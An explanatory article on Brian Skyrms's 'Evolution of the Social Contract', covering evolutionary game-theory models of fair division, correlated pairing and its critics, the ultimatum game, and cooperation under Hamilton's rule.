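# Brian Skyrms's "Evolution of the Social Contract" and the evolution of fair division

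## The book, its question and its basic model of dividing a cake

*Evolution of the Social Contract* is a book by the American philosopher Brian Skyrms about how norms of fairness, cooperation and communication can arise without anyone designing or agreeing to them. Cambridge University Press published it in 1996 and a revised edition in 2014. Skyrms uses evolutionary game theory, the study of how behaviours spread or die out in a population depending on how well they do against one another. In an interview for UC Irvine's *Extraordinarius winner shares his philosophy* (2011), he described the project as social contract theory "done from an evolutionary perspective".

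Skyrms studied economics and philosophy, and joined the University of California, Irvine, in 1980. The London School of Economics (2000) gave the book its 1999 Lakatos Award, a £10,000 prize for an outstanding contribution to the philosophy of science. The School praised Skyrms's skill in using game theory to reinterpret justice, mutual aid, commitment, convention and meaning, and added that readers need no technical background. More recently, Christian Torsell, in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, called the book a classic reference for the evolutionary approach to fairness in bargaining.

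Social contract theorists usually ask what terms rational people would accept if they had to settle the rules of their society from scratch. Thomas Hobbes did so in the seventeenth century, and the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi in the twentieth. Skyrms places himself in a different tradition, which he traces to David Hume and Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Like them, he asks how the contract that people already live under, mostly without ever having stated it, came about and how it may continue to change. The book's epigraph is Hume's example of two rowers who pull together by convention, though neither has promised the other anything.

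His aims are explanatory. He does not argue that equal division is right or criticise rational choice theory as an account of how people ought to choose. He also distinguishes his explanations by strength. Sometimes he can show only that a behaviour could have evolved, sometimes he can describe the range of starting conditions that lead to it, and sometimes he can show that it had to evolve, given any plausible dynamics. The cake model below is of the middle kind, and much of the later argument about it depends on that.

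Skyrms uses the five chapters to show, by degrees, why natural selection need not weed out irrational behaviour, and so why the two traditions need not agree. Chapter 1 sets the evolution of fair division beside the biology of the sex ratio. In chapter 2, people who accept a loss to punish unfair offers survive, even though their strategy is weakly dominated (some alternative is never worse and sometimes better). In chapter 3, even a strongly dominated strategy, one that an alternative always beats, can take over if like meets like often enough, and Skyrms uses this to explain altruism. Chapter 4 covers choices between equally good options, with ownership as the main example, and chapter 5 covers the origin of meaning in signals. For the second edition, Skyrms added later work on bargaining between neighbours and on the mechanisms that bring like together with like, along with anthropologists'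 evidence on bargaining in small societies. He also corrected the chapter on signals.

### Why half?

In Skyrms's basic model, two people must divide a chocolate cake. Neither has any special claim to it, and it will spoil if they cannot agree on a division. Skyrms leaves out the haggling and models only each person's final demand. Each person writes down a claim and hands it to a referee. If the claims add up to no more than the whole cake, each person gets what they claimed and the referee keeps any remainder. Otherwise, the referee takes the whole cake and neither person gets anything. This is called the Nash demand game, after the mathematician John Nash, and is also known as divide-the-dollar or divide-the-cake.

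Nearly everyone would claim half. In an experiment by Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen, every pair of people asked to divide a dollar split it evenly. Skyrms asks why an even split seems obvious, since self-interest alone does not explain it.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. It is strict if any such change leaves that player worse off. Suppose one player claims a share x and the other claims the rest, 1 − x, with both shares above zero. If the first player asks for more, the claims overshoot the cake and that player's payoff drops from x to nothing. If the first player asks for less, that player gets less. The second player is in the same position, so the pair of claims is a strict Nash equilibrium, and nothing in the reasoning required x to be one half. A split of 90 to 10 passes the test as easily as an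 even one. (Both claims have to be positive because someone who claims nothing, against a claim for everything, has nothing to lose by changing.)

Players who cannot foresee each other's claims have even less basis for choosing their own. Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, give the case of Jack, who demands 90 percent because he expects Jill to settle for 10, and Jill, who demands 75 because she expects Jack to settle for 25. Each reasons consistently, but their demands add up to more than 100 percent, so both get nothing.

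Harsanyi and Rawls hoped to derive justice from self-interest by having people choose rules before they know which position they will occupy, behind what Rawls called a veil of ignorance. In the cake problem, two people agree on shares for A and B before a referee decides which of them is A. In Harsanyi's version, each is equally likely to be A, so if A's share is x, each can expect ½·x + ½·(1 − x), which is ½ for any x. Someone who cares only about the expected amount of cake is therefore as content with 99 and 1 as with 50 and 50, and the veil rules out none of the equilibria. A risk-averse person would prefer the even split, but that preference depends on their attitude to risk and not on the veil alone.

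Rawls assigns no odds to the referee's decision and recommends the cautious choice, which is the division whose smallest share is as large as possible. This rule gives equal shares, because the smaller of x and 1 − x is largest at one half. Skyrms objects that the justification for the rule requires both people to act as if the referee were against them, when the referee cannot rule against both, since someone gets the larger piece in any unequal division. He admits that the discussion could go on but does not pursue it.

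### Sex ratios and the Darwinian veil of ignorance

Skyrms looks for a different kind of answer in a puzzle from biology. In 1710 John Arbuthnot, the Queen's physician, published a table of London christenings since 1629. Boys outnumbered girls too regularly for chance to be a plausible explanation. Arbuthnot credited Providence, reasoning that more males die young, so a small surplus at birth leaves a husband for every wife. His explanation does not account for mammals that form harems, which also have roughly equal numbers of each sex even though many of the males never breed.

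Darwin found the main part of the solution in the first edition of *The Descent of Man* but withdrew it in the second. The geneticist Ronald Fisher later gave the full version. Every child has one father and one mother, so if a population of 20 males and 80 females produces 160 young, the males average eight offspring each and the females two. A parent with an inherited tendency to have sons will therefore have more grandchildren than average, and the tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce. A surplus of males has the reverse effect. The argument still holds when some males keep harems. If only half the males breed, each of those has twice as many offspring, so the average per male is unchanged. Fisher added that selection equalizes the total resources parents devote to each sex. This allows a slight surplus of boys at birth, because more boys than girls die before their parents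 have finished raising them.

Skyrms takes from this the idea that a tendency's success depends on what the rest of the population is doing and that an equal division comes about without any parent aiming at it.

He now lets a large population play the cake game. Its members meet in random pairs, the cake stands for expected offspring, and children inherit their parents' claims. Over many meetings, a claim's success depends on what the other players claim, not on which individual makes it. Skyrms calls this the Darwinian veil of ignorance. Unlike Rawls's veil, nobody chooses from behind it. Under this veil, a rule such as "two thirds for me, one third for you" cannot be a population's common practice, because all its members have to deal with one another on the same terms.

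If everyone claims 60 percent, each pair's claims add up to more than the whole cake and both people get nothing, so a newcomer who claims a little under 40 percent does better than the rest. If everyone claims 30 percent, a newcomer who claims somewhat more will get it. The same reasoning rules out every common claim except 50 and 100 percent. A population in which everyone claims the whole cake is technically in equilibrium, since a lone deviant also gets nothing. But a few newcomers who claim 45 percent will sometimes meet each other and get their share, while the others never get anything, so this equilibrium is fragile and one half is the only common claim that can withstand newcomers.

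That would be a neat derivation of equal division if populations had to be uniform, and they do not.

### Modest, Fair and Greedy

To follow mixed populations, Skyrms cuts the options down to three. Modest players claim one third of the cake, Fair players one half and Greedy players two thirds. With random pairing, the chance of meeting a type equals its share of the population, and the average payoffs follow:

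- Modest players can share with anyone, so they always get 1/3.
- Greedy players eat only when they meet a Modest player, so they get 2/3 times the Modest share.
- Fair players eat unless they meet a Greedy player, so they get 1/2 times (1 minus the Greedy share).

The replicator dynamics turns these payoffs into growth rates. If xᵢ is the population share of strategy i, Uᵢ its average payoff and Ū the average payoff of the whole population, then

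dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (Uᵢ − Ū).

A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above the average and shrinks when it is below. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the equation for this in 1978 as a simplified model of reproduction. Economists have since derived it from several models of imitation, in which people copy whatever works for others. Skyrms needs this interpretation to explain how a norm evolves. He considers the equation a natural starting point for studying culture, but not a complete account.

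A version with separate generations is easier to do by hand. Next generation's share is this generation's share times the strategy's payoff, divided by the average payoff. Start with 30 percent Modest, 30 percent Greedy and 40 percent Fair. The average payoff is 0.3 × 0.333 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.30, and one step gives this:

| Type | Share now | Payoff | Share after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
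| Modest | 30% | 0.333 | 33.3% |
| Greedy | 30% | 2/3 × 0.30 = 0.200 | 20.0% |
| Fair | 40% | 1/2 × 0.70 = 0.350 | 46.7% |

The Modest share also grows at first. With fewer Greedy players, the Fair payoff rises to 0.40 and the population average to 0.342, so the Modest share begins to fall at the second step. By the fourth step about 73 percent of the population is Fair, and from there the outcome is certain. In *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models* (2000), Skyrms proved that once more than 70 percent of the population is Fair, the Fair payoff is always the highest, at least 0.35 compared with 1/3 for Modest and at most 0.2 for Greedy. The proof assumes only that the most successful strategy keeps growing, so it holds even if the replicator equation does not describe exactly how people learn.

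If the population instead starts with 45 percent Modest, 45 percent Greedy and 10 percent Fair, Fair players meet a Greedy one almost half the time and average 0.275, less than either of the other types. Their share falls to 8.8 percent after one step and keeps falling. The population ends up half Modest and half Greedy. This is a polymorphism, a stable state in which two or more strategies coexist. Modest players get 1/3, and Greedy players average the same because they get 2/3 half of the time. If Greedy players become more common, they meet each other more often and their payoff drops, so their share falls back to half. A Fair player who enters this population averages only 1/4.

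There is one more mixture in which all three types do equally well: 1/2 Modest, 1/3 Greedy and 1/6 Fair, where everyone again averages 1/3. This one is unstable. A slight push in the wrong direction and the population drifts off towards all Fair or towards the polymorphism. (Populations made up entirely of Modest or entirely of Greedy players also stay put, but only because the missing types have no members to reproduce.)

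The polymorphism is wasteful. In a quarter of all meetings, two Greedy players face each other and lose the whole cake. In another quarter, two Modest players leave a third of it to the referee. Only mixed pairs use the whole cake. The average payoff is 1/3, compared with 1/2 in an all-Fair population, so even the Greedy players would be better off if everyone were Fair. The population still stays as it is, because if only a few people switch to Fair, they do worse than before.

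### Ten dimes, 100,000 starting points

To find out how often a population gets stuck like this, Alexander and Skyrms simulated the division of ten dimes, with claims in whole dimes. They ran the replicator dynamics from each of 100,000 randomly chosen starting populations until the population settled. The payoffs in the last column follow from the game. Those who make the lower claim always receive it, and the mixture lasts only if those who make the higher claim receive the same amount on average.

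| Where the population settled | Runs | Average payoff, in dimes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone claims five | 62,209 | 5 |
| Some claim four, others six | 27,469 | 4 |
| Some claim three, others seven | 8,801 | 3 |
| Some claim two, others eight | 1,483 | 2 |
| Some claim one, others nine | 38 | 1 |

Fair division occurred more often than all the unequal outcomes combined, and the unequal outcomes were rarer the further they were from equality. Alexander and Skyrms found the same pattern when they divided the money into larger or smaller units, and 57 to 63 percent of starting points led to equal shares. Most of the unequal outcomes are also fairly mild. In the four-six polymorphism, two thirds of the population claim four dimes and one third claim six, and people get an average of four dimes instead of the five they would get from equal division.

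The simulation's 62 percent estimates the size of fair division's basin of attraction, the set of starting populations that the dynamics carries to fair division. It would be the probability that a real society arrives at fair division only if real societies had started from randomly picked mixtures, and nobody knows what mixtures they started from.

The economist Peyton Young showed that if people occasionally try out a claim at random, the proportion of time that a population spends at fair division approaches one as these experiments become rarer. Alexander and Skyrms take little comfort from this because the wait would be long. In a population of 10,000 at the four-six polymorphism, about 3,333 people claim six dimes. Claiming five pays better than claiming four only once fewer than a fifth of the population claims six, so 1,334 of those people would have to try claiming five at the same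 moment.

People asked to divide a dollar almost always split it evenly, but the model reaches an even split from fewer than two-thirds of its starting points. Alexander and Skyrms concede that the model falls "somewhat short" as an explanation. In 2000 Skyrms wrote more bluntly that, with random pairing, the power of the dynamics to explain egalitarian norms is "not impressive", and he noted that he had already said so in the book. He proposed dropping the assumption that people meet at random.

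## Correlated pairing and the dispute over fair division

People rarely deal with a random sample of their society. They trade and share with relatives, neighbours and others who picked up their habits in the same place, and such people often behave alike. Skyrms adds this to the cake game with a single number, e. If strategy i makes up a share x of the population, a player of i meets another player of i with probability

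p(i meets i) = x + e(1 − x),

and meets every other type (1 − e) times as often as under random pairing. In effect, players spend a fraction e of their meetings with their own type and draw the rest at random. When e is 0 pairing is random, and when e is 1 like meets only like. With e at 1/5, Fair players who make up 10 percent of the population meet each other in 28 percent of their games.

Correlation helps Fair players, who each get half the cake when they meet, and hurts Greedy players, who get nothing from each other. Modest players get a third of the cake either way.

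### How much correlation is enough

In a population at the Modest-Greedy polymorphism, where m is the Modest share, Greedy players now meet Modest ones with probability (1 − e)m, so they average 2/3 · (1 − e)m. This equals the Modest payoff of 1/3 when (1 − e)m = 1/2. If e = 1/5, the population settles at 5/8 Modest and 3/8 Greedy, compared with an even split under random pairing.

Now let a few Fair players in. Each meets another Fair player with probability e and a Modest player with probability (1 − e)m, which is still 1/2. Both kinds of meeting bring half a cake, so a rare Fair player averages

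1/2 · e + 1/2 · 1/2 = e/2 + 1/4.

The residents average 1/3. Fair players do better than that, and spread, if e is greater than 1/6.

The other obstacle, the unstable mixture in which all three types do equally well, also disappears at the same threshold. In that mixture, the Modest share is 1/(2(1 − e)) and the Greedy share is 1/(3(1 − e)). Both shares grow with e, and at e = 1/6 they add up to the whole population, leaving no Fair players. Above 1/6, every population that contains some Fair players ends up all Fair.

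In Skyrms's own example, e = 1/5, which is just past the threshold, a rare Fair player earns 0.35. The population of 45 percent Modest, 45 percent Greedy and 10 percent Fair, which moved to the polymorphism under random pairing, now moves toward fair division instead. Fair players average 0.32 against a population average of 0.29, and their share rises to 11 percent in one step.

In 2000 Skyrms offered a proof that the result for e = 1/5 holds not just under the replicator dynamics but under any dynamics in which above-average strategies grow, below-average ones shrink and average ones keep their share. The proof requires the Fair payoff to exceed the average in every mixed population, so that the Fair share can only rise. Skyrms checked this with a plot instead of algebra, and there is a small exception. With 44 percent Modest, 56 percent Greedy and almost no Fair players, Fair players earn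 0.276 and the average is 0.278. The conclusion still holds, at least for smooth dynamics, because a population with three strategies can cycle forever only around an equilibrium mixture of all three, and there is none above e = 1/6.

### Bargaining with neighbours

Peyton Young's rare random experiments lead to fair division without any correlation, because fair division is harder to leave than to reach, but the wait is very long. In the ten-dimes game, 1,334 simultaneous switches are enough to move a population of 10,000 out of the four-six polymorphism. To leave fair division, more than 2,000 people would have to claim more than five dimes at once. If fewer do, five is still the best claim. Young calls a state that prevails in this way as experiments become rarer "stochastically stable".

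Alexander and Skyrms found that fair division takes over much faster when people have fixed neighbours. They put 10,000 players on a 100-by-100 grid, where each player's neighbours are the eight people around them. In each generation, everyone plays the ten-dimes game with every neighbour and adds up the winnings. Each player then copies the neighbour who earned the most, if that neighbour earned more than they did. Fair division took over in 9,972 of 10,000 runs from random starts. It took about 16 generations on average, whereas the replicator dynamics needed 46 to settle. In the 28 runs that failed, fewer than 17 people claimed five dimes at the start.

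This model differs from the earlier one in both whom people meet and how they learn. To separate the two effects, Alexander and Skyrms also ran versions in which players drew eight new "neighbours" at random every generation, and versions with a gentler rule of imitation. The table shows how many runs out of 10,000 ended in fair division.

| Rule of imitation | Fixed neighbours | New random neighbours each generation |
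|---|---|---|
| Copy the most successful | 9,972 | 6,833 |
| Copy anyone more successful, in proportion to their success | 9,973 | 6,964 |

Fixed neighbours account for nearly all the difference, and the rule of imitation hardly matters. We can see why by looking at what happens at the edge of a patch of Fair players.

A straight border might separate players who claim five from a mixture of players who claim four or six. One row behind the border, a player who claims five has eight neighbours who also claim five, and earns 40 dimes. Nobody just across the border can earn that much. A player there who claims four earns at most 32. One who claims six gets nothing from the three players opposite, and earns only 30 even if the other five neighbours all claim four. In that case, the player directly opposite earns 35. The players who claim five therefore never switch, and those across the border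 copy them unless someone deeper in the mixture earns more. In the example that Alexander and Skyrms work through, the whole border advances by a row.

A more extreme polymorphism can gain ground for a while. Someone who claims nine, with five neighbours who claim one, earns 45, and all the neighbours copy that claim. But the people in the resulting cluster get nothing from each other, and within two generations those who claim five have regained more ground than they lost.

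Fixed neighbours also shorten the wait that made Young's result unconvincing. Alexander and Skyrms started some populations with no one claiming five, and these ended up alternating between two patterns of fours and sixes. When players could occasionally experiment, a very small cluster of players claiming five was enough to take over the whole grid. This model doesn't require an assumed value for e, because players copy their neighbours and so end up beside others who make the same claim.

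### Why would Greedy players cooperate?

D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, centred their objection on the fact that when everyone correlates, Greedy players hurt themselves by doing so. Skyrms had justified correlation on the grounds that relatives tend to stay near each other. That works if people inherit their bargaining strategies, but D'Arms and colleagues saw no evidence of genes for them, and Skyrms wanted his explanation to cover culture as well. They accepted that some correlation is reasonable where children learn strategies directly from parents and peers. They saw no general reason for it among people who think about what to claim, since a sensible person surrounded by Modest players would become Greedy.

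So they let each type's pairing odds reflect its own interest. Fair players benefit from meeting each other, Modest players do equally well with any partner, and Greedy players benefit from avoiding each other. To model this, they replaced the replicator equation with a simulation of a finite population. The computer draws a player at random, then draws a partner with odds that depend on the first player's strategy, and repeats this until no players are left. When every type had the same correlation, the simulation closely reproduced Skyrms's results.

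Then they let only Fair players correlate, at 0.2, and the polymorphism came back. Greedy players now meet each other no more often than by chance, so the polymorphism is again half Greedy and half Modest. A rare Fair player meets another Fair player with probability e, and otherwise has an even chance of a Modest or a Greedy partner, for an average payoff of 1/4 + e/4. With e at 0.2 that is 0.30, which is too little for Fair players to invade. They would need an e above 1/3. In Skyrms's version, half of the advantage that correlation gives a rare Fair player comes from making Greedy players meet each other.

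Next, D'Arms and colleagues let Greedy players avoid each other to the same degree, −0.2, which makes a Greedy player's chance of meeting another one 20 percent lower than under random pairing. By their rough estimate, this enlarged the polymorphism's basin of attraction by 67 percent. They also added a penalty for being choosy, since someone who holds out for the right partner may end up with none. The penalty rises with the degree of choosiness and the scarcity of suitable partners, so it falls most heavily on Fair players when they are rare, and Modest players incur none. The basin grew by about another 13 percent. They acknowledged that the size of the penalty was arbitrary, but a larger one enlarges the basin further.

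This is a strong objection. It shows that "some correlation" isn't enough to remove the polymorphism, because it matters which players correlate. It doesn't show that unequal division is the likelier outcome.

Skyrms conceded much of this in 2000. He agreed that arbitrary changes in who meets whom can change the outcome, and wrote that a complete explanation would need independent arguments for the required degree of correlation. He did defend the correlated model's structural stability, which D'Arms and colleagues had questioned. A model is structurally stable if it behaves the same way when its equations change slightly. Skyrms showed that the correlated model has this property, unlike his model with random pairing. This does little to answer critics who propose a large change, because structural stability covers only small ones.

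He also suspected that the polymorphism would become unstable again if both kinds of choosiness were stronger. D'Arms and colleagues had reported the opposite, that stronger avoidance among Greedy players only enlarges the basin, even when Fair players' preference for each other rises equally. Judging by the formulas, each side seems to be right over a different range. As long as the two tendencies are equal and below 1/2, they cancel exactly, and a rare Fair player earns 1/4 however strong they are. But once more than two thirds of Fair players' meetings are with each other, they earn over 1/3 from those meetings alone, and Greedy players cannot keep them out. This requires far more correlation than the modest amount Skyrms began with.

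Alexander (2000) replied in *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice* with a theory of such explanations, meant to avoid the methodological criticisms, and a spatial model that reaches fair division more robustly than either Skyrms's model or that of his critics. In an earlier technical report, *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split*, Alexander had called the correlations in the older models artificial and proved a sufficient condition for a spatial population to reach fair division.

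The grid is the better reply, because its correlation comes from how people learn and not from a number the modeller picks. But it answers the objection only for people who can't choose their partners, since a Greedy player on the grid can't leave its neighbours to look for Modest players elsewhere. Alexander and Skyrms thought that bargaining with neighbours might more closely approximate the early phases of human cultural evolution, which is plausible, though they offered no evidence for it. Ernst's *Explaining the social contract* proposed pursuing the question by simulating the population structures of our evolutionary ancestors.

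### Players who toss a coin

Each of Skyrms's three types always makes the same claim. Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, added a fourth type, Mix, which claims one third half of the time and two thirds the other half. A population of Mix players is much like the earlier polymorphism, except that every player makes both claims. The average payoff is again 1/3, and the same amount is wasted.

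A lone Modest or Greedy player also earns 1/3 in this population, but neither can spread, because Mix earns more against each of them than they earn against their own kind. A lone Fair player earns only 1/4. Mix is therefore stable against small numbers of newcomers, as is Fair.

Barrett and colleagues noted that enough correlation would still let Fair players take over. The amount needed follows from the payoffs. A rare Fair player gets 1/2 against other Fair players and averages 1/4 against Mix players, so its overall average is 1/4 + e/4. This exceeds 1/3 only if e is above 1/3, and Skyrms's 1/5 is well below that.

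Chance makes matters worse in a finite population, where everyone playing Mix is more robust than a polymorphism of Modest and Greedy players, even without correlation. Barrett and colleagues could not determine whether Fair is more robust than Mix. They also doubted that people who choose their partners would produce the correlation Skyrms needed, and expected the pattern that D'Arms and colleagues had modelled. Schamehom (2006) simulated the critics' models again in a master's thesis, *The Viability of Skyrms' Divide the Cake Model*, and judged that such alternatives leave fair division only somewhat more likely than its rival.

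Torsell avoids the dispute over pairing with a more recent model of how preferences, rather than claims, spread. Two types of players compete under random pairing. Selfish players care only about their own share, while fair-minded players also dislike any gap between the two shares. With ten units to divide and a moderate dislike of gaps, a fair-minded player who gets 2.5 to the other's 7.5 values that outcome at only 1.25. Partners play each other repeatedly and learn from experience what to claim, but only material winnings determine which type spreads. The fair-minded type takes over from any starting mixture, as long as types with higher winnings grow faster. This result depends on learning, because the types of the two players affect how fast they settle on a division and which one they choose.

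### Greens and yellows

In all these models, players know nothing about a stranger that could guide their claims. Real people can often see a stranger's sex, age or race. In *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, O'Connor (2022) argues that this changes the expected outcome. She starts with a population of greens and yellows, who are alike in everything but colour. They divide ten units, each claiming three, five or seven. Players can claim different amounts depending on whether the other player shares their colour, and they learn only from their own group.

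Nothing changes within each colour. Between the colours, there are three stable outcomes: both groups claim five, greens claim seven and yellows three, or the reverse.

The unequal outcomes avoid the waste of the earlier polymorphism. When a green meets a yellow, both know who claims seven, so they never overclaim or leave anything unclaimed. Skyrms's Darwinian veil of ignorance ruled out such a one-sided rule as a common practice, but when groups are visible, everyone can follow the rule "seven for greens, three for yellows". A yellow who claims five from a green gets nothing, so no individual yellow can gain by resisting.

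Whether populations end up there depends on how people learn. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young 2000), agents meet partners at random and remember what earlier partners claimed. Each then makes the claim that would have done best against that history. The colours, which modellers call tags, mean nothing at the start. O'Connor reports that two such groups reach equal division most often, but also consistently end up in one of the two unequal outcomes. Axtell and colleagues stress that the resulting expectations can last a long time even when they arose from purely random events and have no prior justification.

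So tags alone make inequality possible, though in this model equality is still the most common result. O'Connor goes further and argues that, under many reasonable conditions, even groups that differ only in their tags are very likely to end up with an unequal division. People need only recognise social categories, let these affect what they do, and learn to do what benefits them. Differences in power between the groups make inequality even more likely. If greens have something to fall back on when bargaining fails, a low claim is hardly better for them than no deal, so they are slower to learn to make one and more often end up with the larger share. Differences in size also make inequality more likely. Members of a small group meet outsiders more often than members of a large group do, so they learn faster how to deal with them. They often learn to make safe, low claims first, and the larger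 group then learns to exploit this. Under other payoffs the faster learners can gain instead, but O'Connor also cites an experiment with human subjects in which the smaller groups tended to do worse.

Unequal division also requires that people cannot leave their group. If yellows can become greens, those with low payoffs switch, and the population becomes a single group again. In a model by Popa and colleagues that O'Connor describes, the more powerful group therefore has an incentive to adopt markers that set it apart.

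## Cooperation, punishment and the origin of meaning

In the cake game, evolution and rational self-interest do not directly conflict. Claiming half is one of many rational choices, and the evolutionary dynamics determine which one a population ends up with. In his next two chapters, Skyrms asks how behaviour that goes against self-interest could survive.

### Turning down free money

In the ultimatum game, the proposer seems to have all the bargaining power. She announces how much of a good she wants, and the responder can only accept or refuse. If he accepts, he gets the rest; otherwise neither gets anything. Skyrms (2014), in *Fairness and commitment*, gives the standard reasoning that the responder will accept even a small amount, since something is better than nothing, so the proposer asks for almost everything. But people in laboratory experiments regularly refuse low offers.

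Suppose there are ten euros to divide, and proposers ask for either nine or five. If the proposer asks for five, a responder who would refuse a single euro and one who accepts anything both get five. If the proposer asks for nine, the responder who refuses gets nothing and the one who accepts gets one. Refusing is never better and sometimes worse, so it is weakly dominated by accepting anything.

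A threat to refuse a low offer would help the responder if the proposer believed it. Skyrms illustrates this with the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which retaliates automatically so that its builders cannot change their minds, and which deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. A responder who could commit himself to a minimum share and announce it first would in effect become the proposer. In the basic game he can't do this, and once he has received a low offer, refusing it only costs him money.

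Such punishers may nevertheless survive evolution, and a simplified population shows why. Everyone plays both roles. Punishers ask for five euros and refuse an offer of one. Easygoing players ask for five and accept anything. Takers ask for nine and accept anything. If 70 percent of the population are punishers, 20 percent easygoing players and 10 percent takers, the average winnings from one game in each role are 9.5 euros for punishers, 9.6 for easygoing players and 7.3 for takers. Takers earn least because the punishers, who are the majority, refuse their offers.

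The takers therefore dwindle. Meanwhile, punishers earn less than easygoing players, but only because they refuse takers' offers, so the gap shrinks as the takers disappear. Once the takers are gone, nobody makes a low offer, and punishers and easygoing players earn the same. Takers cannot return as long as punishers make up more than 4/9 of the population, because a rare taker's proposals then earn less than five euros on average.

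Nothing keeps the punishers' share above 4/9, however, so it can drift lower by chance and let takers come back. Two other models, by Gale and colleagues in 1995 and by Rand and colleagues in 2013, add a steady supply of mutants. They rely on proposers losing more from their mistakes than responders do. A responder who refuses one euro out of ten loses one euro, but a proposer who offers one euro to a responder who would have accepted two loses eight. Selection therefore removes proposers who offer too little faster than responders who refuse low offers.

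Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, found that this difference accounted for little of the result. The models drew mutants evenly from the whole range of possible offers, so the average mutant offered more and demanded more than a population that selection had pushed towards low offers. When Akdeniz and van Veelen let mutants differ only slightly from their parents, average offers and the minimums that responders would accept both fell. They also compared the models with laboratory experiments. If refusing never brings any benefit, zero should be the most common minimum and higher minimums should be steadily rarer, but the experiments don't show this pattern.

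They prefer a model in which proposers can sometimes find out how little a responder will take, so that a responder known to refuse low offers gets better ones. This gives the responder a commitment that others can see, which he lacked in the plain game. The small-population model above does not predict steadily rarer minimums, so that test does not count against it, but only because the model allows many different mixtures and does not predict which will occur.

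In the second edition, Skyrms added anthropologists' studies that found that small-scale societies play the game in very different ways. A collection he cites elsewhere, edited by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, covers fifteen such societies. He connects the variation to the framing of social norms, the idea that people play an unfamiliar game by the rules of whatever familiar situation it resembles. The variation counts against the view that humans have a single built-in response to unfair offers. It fits better with a model that has several possible outcomes, though we can't use the model to predict which outcome a given society will reach.

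### Cooperating at a loss

Cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma costs something every time, whereas being willing to refuse low offers costs nothing once nobody makes them. Each player can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b, or can defect and keep the money. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c | −c |
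| Defect | b | 0 |

Whatever the partner does, defecting is better by c. Cooperation is strongly dominated, even though two cooperators do better than two defectors.

*Mutual aid* (Skyrms 2014) begins with a Victorian dispute over whether cooperation can exist in nature. Thomas Henry Huxley described life outside the family as a Hobbesian war of each against all, and the anarchist Petr Kropotkin replied with a series of articles on animals that help one another. Huxley would be right if individuals were paired at random, because cooperators and defectors would meet the same mixture of partners, so defectors would stay ahead by c and take over.

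Now let players meet their own type more often than by chance, using the same e as in the cake game. If x is the cooperators' share, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x + e(1 − x), and a defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − e)x. The average payoffs are

cooperators: b[x + e(1 − x)] − c

defectors: b(1 − e)x.

Subtracting the second from the first cancels every term containing x and leaves eb − c. Cooperators therefore earn more exactly when eb > c, whether they are rare or common. With b = 3 and c = 1, e must exceed 1/3.

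| e | Cooperators' share | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 10% | −0.16 | 0.24 |
| 1/5 | 90% | 1.76 | 2.16 |
| 1/2 | 10% | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 1/2 | 90% | 1.85 | 1.35 |

The correlation of 1/5 that was enough for fair division is too little here.

The condition is a form of Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton proposed in the 1960s to explain why animals make sacrifices for relatives. Under that rule, a tendency to help spreads when relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. Here e takes the place of relatedness. The derivation doesn't depend on genes or families, so any process that tends to pair individuals with the same strategy will do. The cooperators' share cancels out because helping costs c and delivers b regardless of what the partner does. In a dilemma without that property, the required e can change with the cooperators' share.

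Defection dominates cooperation because it does better against any given partner, but cooperation can still win if correlation gives the two types different partners. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the social contract*, illustrates this with the extreme case, e = 1, where cooperators meet only cooperators and defectors meet only defectors. Any single cooperator would still gain by defecting on their partner, but defectors never get cooperative partners.

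Skyrms calls the principle at work a "Darwinian categorical imperative", after Immanuel Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Under perfect correlation, the winning strategy is the one that does best when everyone who meets it uses it too. The resemblance is only in the outcome, since nobody in the population consults the rule, and Skyrms isn't arguing that anyone should. With weaker correlation, the outcome only partly matches the rule, as the first two rows of the table show.

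### Where the correlation comes from

The second edition discusses five sources of correlation: the family, partner choice, reciprocity, interaction with neighbours, and a kind of group selection. Relatives tend to share both genes and habits. Neighbours who copy one another end up beside players like themselves, as on the bargaining grid. In laboratory studies of partner choice that Skyrms cites, cooperators learned to associate with one another if they had the opportunity and the information. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma defectors want cooperative partners too, so the objection that D'Arms and colleagues raised about Greedy players also applies here.

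In John Maynard Smith's haystack model, group selection can favor cooperation. Field mice settle in haystacks at random in autumn, breed there for several generations and scatter when farmers take the haystacks down in spring. Defectors outbreed cooperators in every mixed haystack, but haystacks with only cooperators produce more mice. If the haystacks stand long enough, this can more than make up for the cooperators' losses in mixed haystacks.

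Skyrms illustrates reciprocity with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. After every round there is a 60 percent chance of another with the same partner. Tit for Tat players cooperate first and then copy the partner's last move. On average, they earn 7.5 against each other and 4 against a player who always defects. Players who always defect earn 7 against Tit for Tat and 5 against each other. Tit for Tat therefore does better only if it starts with more than two thirds of the population. If the population starts evenly split, everyone ends up defecting.

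The rule eb > c is limited because it treats the correlation e as fixed, so that a few cooperators can invade whenever e is large enough. Under reciprocity, e depends on the current mix of players, and a rare Tit for Tat player meets almost no one who will cooperate in return. Skyrms admits that reciprocity and the haystack model can explain how cooperation lasts but not how it began. Robert Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that it began among kin.

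Correlation can also favour spite. If players mostly meet players of the other type, a strategy that hurts its user can spread because it hurts others more. Some *E. coli* bacteria make a poison that kills other strains, though making it reduces their own reproduction. A few poisoners can't invade in a well-stirred beaker, but a clump of them can take over in a petri dish, where bacteria meet mainly their neighbours. Skyrms also counts punishment that harms the punisher as spite, and thinks that researchers who call it altruistic overlook its darker uses, such as burning heretics.

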